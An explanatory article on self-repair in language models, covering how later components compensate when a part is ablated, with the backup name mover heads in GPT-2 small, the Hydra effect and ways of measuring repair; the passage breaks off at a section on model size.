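# Self-repair and backup components: how compensation distorts ablation evidence in language models

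## What an ablation measures and how compensation misleads it

In an ablation, a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network and observes how the output changes. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. As in lesion studies in neuroscience, the assumption is that losing a part that matters should do damage. In language models the damage is often smaller than expected, because later parts of the network change their own output and make up some of the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described this effect in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and later work mostly calls it self-repair. Because of self-repair, a part can have a small ablation effect even if it does a great deal in the intact model, which makes it hard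 to distinguish from a part that does little.

### How a transformer builds a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, outputs a probability for each possible next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and each layer adds its result to what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

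Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer). The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, gathers information from the positions with high weights, and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons detects some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a single head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron.

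After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the result into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum too. If Cᵢ is the output of component i at the final position, w the direction in the unembedding that belongs to the correct token, and σ the divisor in the final normalisation, then, leaving out constant terms,

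logit = (C₁·w + C₂·w + … + Cₙ·w) / σ

so that every component has its own term in the logit. There is one catch. The divisor σ depends on the whole stream, so changing any component changes σ as well, and with it every other term. The usual practice is to treat σ as a constant, fixed at its value in the original run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does exactly this in order to get contributions that add up.

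Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many experiments track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities because it matches the additive way the model works. A component can add 2 to a logit regardless of what the other components contribute, but the resulting rise in probability could be one percentage point or forty, depending on those contributions.

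### What an ablation puts in place of a component

An ablation replaces a component's output during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) without changing the weights. It has to insert some vector because later layers need one from every component. Three replacements are common in the literature. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation inserts the component's output on a different input.

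The choice of ablation method determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so deleting it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found the results noisy. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the dataset. If every prompt calls for a person's name, a mean-ablated head may still add the information that a name comes next to the residual stream, but not which name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about resample ablation, and credits both methods with keeping the model closer to its usual range of activations.

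Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation lowers performance. It deletes information about the input, whose effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. To estimate the effect of spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage on one task for each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. For the median component, that damage was 11% of what zero ablation caused, 18% of what resample ablation caused and 33% of what mean ablation caused. They attribute all of the excess damage to spoofing. An ablation can therefore greatly exaggerate a component's importance, whereas compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Both errors can occur in the same experiment, and they may not cancel.

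### Direct effect and total effect

Two quantities describe what a component contributes to a prediction. Its direct effect is its own term in the sum above, which is what its output adds to the logit of the chosen token when no later component responds. A researcher can calculate this from an ordinary run without ablating anything. Its total effect is the change in the final output after ablating the component and letting the model recompute everything that follows. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) express the distinction in the language of causal inference. Both effects come from changing a single component, but the direct effect also requires resetting all the others to their original values so that the change doesn't spread.

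A component's direct and total effects can differ widely for harmless reasons. A head near the start of the model may have almost no direct effect and a large total effect, because later components use what it writes. But in the seven-billion-parameter model they studied, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect, measured by ablation, was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. They say the natural expectation is that it would be at least as large, because ablation removes the component's own term and may also disrupt whatever depended on that component.

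Something after the ablated component must then be offsetting the loss. Compensation is any such change, whatever its cause. Self-repair is the measured amount of compensation, calculated as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect.

### Two heads and four runs

An invented example with two attention heads shows how compensation distorts ablation results. Head A comes earlier in the model and adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. Head B comes later and adds nothing while A is intact, but adds 1.6 when A is ablated. Suppose all the other components together contribute a constant 3.0, the final normalisation stays fixed, and an ablated head adds nothing to the logit. There are four runs to compare.

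| Run | A adds | B adds | Correct logit | Cost of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 | none |
| A ablated | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| B ablated | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time sees only the second and third rows, and is likely to underrate A and dismiss B. A supplies 2.0 in the intact model, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.4, and ablating B causes no drop. Adding these results predicts a drop of 0.4 when both heads are ablated, but the actual drop is 2.0.

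B is harder to detect than A. Anyone who computes A's direct effect will see that it is 2.0, while its ablation effect is only 0.4. B's direct effect and ablation effect are both zero, so the intact model may offer no way to distinguish it from a third head, C, that never contributes anything. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a model can contain a backup and an irrelevant component that match in their activations, in how sensitive the output is to them and in their single-ablation effects, and that differ only once the primary component is removed. The proof shows that such a pair can exist, and it concerns a backup that is perfectly dormant. Backups in trained models may leave some trace in the intact run. Still, the result means that no score computed for each component from the intact model alone is guaranteed to find every backup.

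Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difficulty with logic gates. If an output needs both of two parts (an AND gate), removing either one breaks it, so single ablations find both. If either part is enough (an OR gate), removing one alone changes nothing, so single ablations find neither. Heads A and B act roughly like an OR gate, although they are not symmetric and the compensation is slightly incomplete. Wang and colleagues use a similar toy case involving circuits, which are sets of components said to produce a given behaviour. Their model runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines them with an OR, so a description that includes only one circuit fully reproduces the behaviour but omits the other circuit.

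### The inference at risk

When other components compensate for an ablated one, we can't conclude that it matters little just because removing it changed little. Much work relies on some version of this inference. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list circuit discovery, the attribution of outputs to components, and the evaluation of unlearning (attempts to make a model lose particular knowledge) as areas where researchers infer a component's contribution from ablations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes an automated circuit search that discards every connection whose replacement changes the task score by less than a threshold. It also cites a series of studies in which researchers removed many heads or whole layers from transformers with little loss. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may partly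 explain why single heads are so easy to remove.

With a cut-off of 0.5, a search that tests each head against the intact model discards both A and B. If the search instead leaves discarded heads ablated as it proceeds, the order of testing determines which head appears in the published circuit. Testing A first removes A, which raises the effect of ablating B to 1.6, so the search keeps B as the important head. If it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A.

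Rushing and Nanda respond to this worry themselves, arguing that circuit analysis only has to separate the components that matter from those that do not. Because a few components matter far more than the rest and repair is usually partial, they argue, an important component will tend to clear the threshold even after losing much of its measured effect. They grant that borderline components may be misclassified. The reply is reasonable for A, which passes if the cut-off is lowered to 0.3, but it does not help with B, whose measured effect is zero and therefore falls below any positive threshold.

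### How important is head A?

The question now has more than one correct answer. In the intact model, A contributes 2.0. Removing A while B is available causes a drop of 0.4, and removing it after B has gone causes a drop of 2.0. A's contribution can also be averaged over the two orders of removal, which gives 1.2, and the same method gives B 0.8. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

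Each of these numbers is valid, and which one a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Li and Janson define a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. By that definition 0.4 is correct, because the model can manage almost as well without A. An engineer who wants to delete one head to save computation can also use 0.4, provided that no other heads are deleted. Someone explaining how the intact model reached its answer needs the 2.0, and would be wrong to report that A plays a minor part. Rushing and Nanda consider the extreme case of a component that has a high direct effect but whose loss later components fully compensate for. They ask whether such a component is irrelevant, or important yet compensated for, and conclude that its "true effect" is unclear.

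The effect that single ablations miss can be quantified. Gong and colleagues write the effect of removing a set of components as the sum of their separate effects plus terms for their interactions. For the two heads, this gives 2.0 = 0.4 + 0 + 1.6, where 1.6 is the interaction term. Measuring it requires ablating both heads together (a joint ablation). This is easy with two heads, but GPT-2 small has 144, which make 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough either, because a backup may stay idle until several primary heads are removed at once.

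## The first documented case: backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small

Heads A and B have real counterparts in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues came across them in 2022 while working out how the model performs one narrow task. They had identified three heads that appeared to supply the answer, and ablated all three together to check whether they had missed any similar ones. The model still favored the right answer almost as strongly as before.

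### The task and its circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". "John" is the subject of the second clause and occurs twice, while "Mary" is the indirect object and occurs once. A model can find the answer by collecting the names in the prompt, discarding any that repeat and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, with the names in either order.

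They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that retraces part of the study, gives figures for a single prompt. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, and "John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%, so the logit difference is 2.74. On eight other prompts it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, so individual prompts can be well above or below an average of about 3.5.

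The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven classes. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting layers and heads from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
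| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10, 10.2, 11.9, 11.2, 9.7 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

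The duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", and their output there indicates the position of the first "John". S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position of the prompt, where the name movers operate. The information reduces the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to.

Negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is hedging, since a less confident prediction gets a lower training loss when it is wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports in its appendix that a negative mover head in the larger GPT-2 medium instead lowers the logit of the repeated name, which helps the correct answer.

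### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues needed replacement activations that carried no information about the answer. They took them from a second set of prompts, the ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". For mean ablation, which they call a knockout, they replaced a head's output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template. Averaging over the IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition of a name, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. They averaged within a template to keep the grammar intact, because a given position plays different grammatical roles in different templates.

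Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's own effect on the logits from its effect through later heads. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC counterpart and stored every head's output. They then reran the IOI prompt, replacing one head's output with its ABC value and freezing all other heads at their IOI values. The resulting change in the logit difference reflects only paths that bypass all other heads. MLP and normalisation outputs could still change, so this measure includes somewhat more than the head's strictly direct effect.

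Swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Swapping 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise, and they called these negative name movers. They then worked backwards, using the same method to find the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and then the heads that those depend on.

They also checked that the name movers copy names. On average, the three heads gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. They then simulated a head attending fully to one name. For each of the three name movers, that name was among the top five tokens favoured by the head's output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Using only the weights, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their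 Parameters* (2024) also classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them.

### Ablating all three name movers

By this stage there was good evidence that the name movers produce the answer. But most classes in the circuit contained several heads doing much the same thing, so there could have been more name movers to find. Wang and colleagues therefore ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, and the logit difference fell by only about 5%, which would lower the average from 3.56 to roughly 3.4.

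Wang and colleagues had already found that the three heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model, although this result alone would suggest that the heads hardly matter. They therefore looked for whatever had taken over by repeating the path patching with the name movers ablated and comparing the results with those from the intact model.

Heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had also become less negative, and 10.7 now had a positive effect. Both changes helped offset the lost signal. The change in the negative heads is easier to explain if, as *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) puts it, they write against names that earlier components have already begun to copy.

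The change in head 10.7 also shows that the class names describe what heads do in the intact model. A researcher who first examined GPT-2 small after the name movers were ablated would have classified 10.7 as a head that supports the answer.

Later reruns show the same pattern, though the size of the loss varies. Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 0.28 from a starting logit difference of 2.57, or about 11%, and *Mechanistic Tomography* reproduces the backup behaviour with both mean and zero ablation. Each percentage measures only the loss that remained after the rest of the model had compensated. Wang and colleagues did not calculate how much of the loss this compensation offset.

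### The eight backup heads

The list of backup heads depends partly on a cut-off. Some of the heads that supported the answer after the ablation were S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%. In their appendix on the backups, they call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

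They then examined what these heads do before the name movers are ablated, and sorted them into four groups:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, both in where they attend and in what they write.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both names.
- 11.2 pays more attention to the first "John" and mostly writes in favour of that name.
- 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

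Only the first group fits the idea of a spare name mover. A head that copies both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, and 11.2 should reduce it. The grouping describes the intact model, so it can't explain how 11.2 supports "Mary" once the name movers are removed. The paper is also inconsistent about 9.7, which copies the second "John" according to the main text but writes negatively according to the appendix. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate the diversity among these heads thoroughly.

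None of the eight heads is a perfectly dormant backup like those in Gong and colleagues' proof. There were some hints in the intact model, such as small positive effects and, in four heads, attention patterns typical of a name mover. But a ranked list of effects would have given a researcher no reason to single these heads out before ablating the name movers.

### Do backups belong in the circuit?

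Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and left the MLP layers unchanged.

Faithfulness requires C to perform about as well as M. The 26-head circuit's logit difference is 0.46 lower than the model's, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. This figure depends on how the circuit is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, and finds that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices.

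Measuring faithfulness can't reveal that a circuit is missing backup heads, because it compares the circuit with an intact model, in which the name movers are present and the backups add little. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit with no backup heads, no negative name movers and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, slightly less than the circuit that included the backups.

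The purpose of the completeness test is to expose such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. Formally, for every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means the circuit without K. Let K be the three name movers. The full model without them keeps about 95% of its logit difference. The naive circuit without them has no heads left to copy the name, so its performance collapses and the score is large. With the eight backups included, the circuit can recover in the same way as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of logic gates, and finds that OR gates typically link several backup paths for one function.

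A full completeness test is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and every score was small for their circuit. They then searched for bad cases by building up K one head at a time, and found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these subsets combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head. The naive circuit had similarly large scores under the same search. Adding the backups therefore made the circuit match the model more closely under the ablations that had revealed them, and under similar ones, but the circuit still fails to predict what the model does after some ablations that combine different classes of heads.

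Whether a backup belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Backups add little to an explanation of how the intact model reaches "Mary", but an explanation that also predicts the effects of ablations must include them. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain both, so they included heads that contribute little on ordinary IOI prompts.

### How each backup earned its place

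Completeness alone would let a researcher add heads without limit, since the whole model is trivially complete. The minimality test sets a limit by requiring every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set K of other heads such that, once K has gone, removing v as well changes the result noticeably:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Being able to choose K is essential for testing backups, because removing a backup from the complete circuit has little effect while the name movers are still there. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the name movers first. They then removed six of the backups one after another, measuring each from the logit difference left by the previous removal. When testing 11.9 or 9.0, they also removed the negative heads and all the other backups beforehand.

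| Backup head | Logit difference before its removal | After its removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 11.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

All eight heads count as having a nontrivial effect, because Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of the model's logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely exceed it, each with a drop of 0.04. The ranking is also odd, since head 9.0 closely resembles a name mover but has one of the smallest effects, while 11.2 has the largest even though it favours the wrong name in the intact model. The order of removal may explain some of this, because each head is tested with a different set of other heads still in place. Each head can make a difference under the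 chosen conditions, but the size of its effect is a poor guide to how much of the original compensation it supplied.

In the same procedure for the name movers, removing 9.9 and then 10.0 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 1.91, but removing 9.6 after them unexpectedly raised it to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passes because the score is based on the size of the change, regardless of sign. Removing 9.6 can change the output of later heads, including the negative name movers, and this may have outweighed the loss of 9.6's own contribution. The starting value of 2.62 is also lower than the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result, so the table is more useful for comparing neighbouring rows than for judging absolute levels.

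*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) finds similar irregularities when testing the connections between heads. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections can be removed, but faithfulness does not decline steadily as more are removed. The paper takes this as a sign of complex mechanisms such as the negative heads.

### What Wang and colleagues left open

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that dropout causes the compensation. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so the model has to cope with missing parts, and spare heads would be one way of doing so. They did not compare models trained with and without dropout, and they say in the appendix that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism remain unclear.

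A footnote in the same paper raises another possibility: training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs can look redundant when studied on only a narrow slice of the training data. IOI prompts are a very narrow slice. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backup heads also push the output towards the correct next token, so the backups evidently do some work outside this task. If this explanation is right, "backup" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, which may not be what training shaped them to do.

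GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer other than the first, but ablating all the MLP layers after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The layers may compensate for one another, or each may make a small contribution that matters only in total. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work, along with the question of whether compensation occurs on other tasks.

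## Measuring how much of an ablation is repaired

The 5% drop that Wang and colleagues measured after ablating the three name movers is only the loss that remained after repair. Estimating the repair also requires knowing how far the logit difference would have fallen if no later component had responded, which can be estimated from the ablated component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues compared this expected loss with the measured loss for whole layers in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda did the same for single attention heads a year later.

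### The Hydra experiment

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters, trained in the same way as DeepMind's larger Chinchilla model. They were trying to automate ablation studies when they noticed that the model's computations changed under repeated ablations. To study this, they took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to supply the object, here "baseball".

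On every prompt they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model considered most likely. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that a shift in all the logits at once would not count as an effect. They then measured the importance of each attention layer and each MLP layer in two ways:

- The unembedding measure is the layer's direct effect at the last position, with the normalisation factor fixed at its value in the original run.
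- The ablation measure is the layer's total effect under resample ablation.

Results from a single replacement varied widely, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and averaged the effects. On average, the ablated layer's own contribution then fell to roughly zero. Mean ablation instead averages the layer's outputs first and inserts the resulting vector, which the model may never produce on any real input.

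The ablation measure was smaller than the unembedding measure on most prompts and in most layers, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers, so ranking layers by ablation would give quite a different order from ranking them by direct effect.

### What changes after the ablated layer

To find which layers compensated for an ablation, McGrath and colleagues calculated every layer's direct effect in the intact model and again after ablating a single layer. Ablating a layer can't change the layers before it, so any compensation has to appear in a later layer.

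In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the most likely token than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one, although they concede that the comparison is loose because the replacement is usually incomplete. Several later MLP layers also helped compensate by lowering the token's logit less than before. The effect appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup behaviour.

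In these examples, layer 20 replaced some of the lost logit, but it is unclear whether it also replaced other information from layer 18 that later layers would have used. McGrath and colleagues say that settling this would require more detailed experiments with multiple ablations, and they describe the evidence from individual examples as largely anecdotal.

### Results for all layers and prompts

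They therefore ablated every layer on every prompt. For each ablation they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers, and called the total the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect in the intact model)

For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's original direct effect across prompts. The slope is the amount of compensation that accompanies each additional logit of direct effect, and the variance explained measures how closely individual prompts follow the line.

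The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, so the direct effect of that layer on a prompt was a very good predictor of how much the later layers would compensate. The slope, not the variance explained, shows how much of the loss they restored. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored approximately 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where it was strongest. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

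The 70% figure doesn't apply to the whole model. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers had almost no direct effect to compare it with. The last layers had direct effects, but few layers came after them to compensate. After early ablations, the compensation came mostly from attention layers. At layer 23, where the fit was closest, almost all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the token less. Hardly any came from another attention layer taking over, which is the behavior that gave the Hydra effect its name.

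### A formula for single heads

Rushing and Nanda thought that removing a whole attention layer at once might be too drastic. They expected cleaner results from ablating one head at a time. They also wanted to know whether self-repair occurs on ordinary text, since the earlier evidence came from prompts about names and facts. They tracked the logit of the token that actually came next in the text, which isn't always the one the model considered most likely, and defined

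self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If the ablation removes all of it, ΔDE is −0.5, and the logit would fall by 0.5 with no other changes. It falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means changes elsewhere replaced 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head had supplied. For the invented heads A and B from earlier, the formula gives −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6 when A is ablated, which is the amount B adds.

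Interpreting the sign of the result requires knowing the head's original direct effect. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows are invented to show the remaining possibilities.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
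| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a suppressing head |

The last two rows have the same self-repair value but represent opposite situations. In the last row, the head was holding the token's logit down, so removing the head should raise the logit by 0.5, but it rises by only 0.2 because later components restore some of the suppression. In the row above, the head was supporting the token, and removing it lowers the logit by more than the head itself contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head's output, and they advise against treating it as self-repair.

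In practice they often plot −DE in place of ΔDE, assuming that an ablated head no longer affects the chosen token. This is reasonable for their experiment because they took each replacement output from an unrelated piece of text. It is riskier on a narrow dataset, where two prompts may share an answer. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit for "baseball", and the replacement comes from another prompt about a baseball player, where the head contributes 0.5 to the same logit. The ablation then removes only 1.5. If the logit falls by 0.3, the self-repair is 1.2, but using −DE would give 1.7. Measuring the head's direct effect again after the ablation avoids this error.

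The formula can also be divided into parts. Self-repair equals the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus a remainder that Rushing and Nanda attribute to the final normalisation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses a similar breakdown to divide up the repair after an ablation of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. If a later component c contributes x_c to the logit difference before the ablation and y_c afterwards, its share is

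(y_c − x_c) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. By this measure, the two negative name movers account for 39% of the repair. This is a share of the total repair, and doesn't indicate what fraction of the name movers' contribution the model recovered.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses Rushing and Nanda's formula to track self-repair of head 9.9, a name mover, while fine-tuning a model on IOI prompts. Self-repair increased linearly for a time and then changed abruptly. The formula measures self-repair in logits, so the increase could mean either that the model repairs a larger share of the head's lost contribution or that the head contributes more and there is more to repair.

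### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran their main experiment on Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models of different sizes, using a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They ablated each head separately and, for every token, measured the head's direct effect and the change in the logit. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models and on models from the GPT-2 and Llama families, sometimes with less text.

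Most heads have a large direct effect on only a small proportion of tokens. A head that copies names, for instance, may contribute little in a passage without names. An average over all the text would mostly cover tokens on which the head does very little, so small unrelated changes could obscure the repair. To avoid this, Rushing and Nanda selected the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect, or 20,000 out of a million. The averages they report therefore measure self-repair on the tokens where a head contributes most, rather than on a typical token.

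In all the model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens. In Pythia-1B, these included heads in the last layer. No attention or MLP layer comes after those heads, so the repair must come from the final normalisation.

Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as noisy. They also call it imperfect, because ablating a repaired head still lowers the logit by a small but noticeable amount on average. They therefore think ablations can still identify the most important components.

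The average amount of repair differs widely between heads, even within a layer, and Rushing and Nanda say their results rule out a rule such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%". The amount of repair also differs between tokens for the same head. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed repair on average, but on individual tokens the amount ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to far more. When repair exceeds the direct effect, ablating the head raises the logit of the correct token and improves the prediction.

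For the other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect on a token gave no clear indication of how much the logit would change. This is more surprising for 20.14, because its direct effects are substantial. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair some heads like this almost completely. They had hoped that ablating smaller components would produce a cleaner relationship, but it did not.

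Some of the variation may come from the ablations themselves. Ahmad and colleagues note that zero, mean and resample ablation don't let the experimenter control how much of the relevant signal they remove. They studied models judging whether statements were true or false, and placed every possible replacement on a scale where +1 is the component's original output, 0 is an output that doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 is the output for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation landed at different points for different prompts. With resample ablation, the point depends on which other prompt supplies the replacement. Subtracting the measured change in direct effect corrects for some of this variation, but only in the part of the output that acts directly on the logit. Later components may respond to other information in the same output, and ablations will also vary in how much of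 that information they remove.

### Turning repair into a percentage

Dividing self-repair by a head's direct effect gives the percentage of the head's contribution that the model repaired, but this percentage can be absurd when the direct effect is small. Suppose that on one token a head contributes 2.0 to the logit and the model repairs 1.0, or 50%. On another token the head contributes only 0.01, but the logit happens to rise by 0.29 after the ablation. Self-repair is then 0.3, or 3,000% of the direct effect, and the average of the two percentages is 1,525%.

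Rushing and Nanda ran into this problem when they averaged such fractions over the full text. To solve it, they kept only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each fraction to between 0% and 100%. In the two-token example, clipping gives an average of 75%.

Clipping makes the average easier to read but changes what it means. If the model overcorrects on three of ten tokens and breakage occurs on the other seven, the clipped average is 30%, even though the model did not repair 30% of the loss on any token. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that one of their clipped averages, for the share due to normalisation, could have a similar explanation.

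Researchers can also add up the repair over all tokens and divide by the sum of the direct effects. For the two tokens this gives 1.3 / 2.01, or 65%. Tokens on which the head contributes little no longer distort the result, although overcorrection on some tokens can still cancel breakage on others. McGrath and colleagues fitted a line, which also avoids dividing prompt by prompt. Since these methods can give quite different answers for the same data, a percentage is hard to interpret unless the researcher explains how they calculated it.

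### Does the amount of repair depend on model size?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same basic calculation to compare six Pythia models on the IOI task. They added up the direct contributions of the ablated heads and subtracted the actual drop in the logit difference to get the total repair. They then divided the average repair by the average contribution removed to get a percentage.

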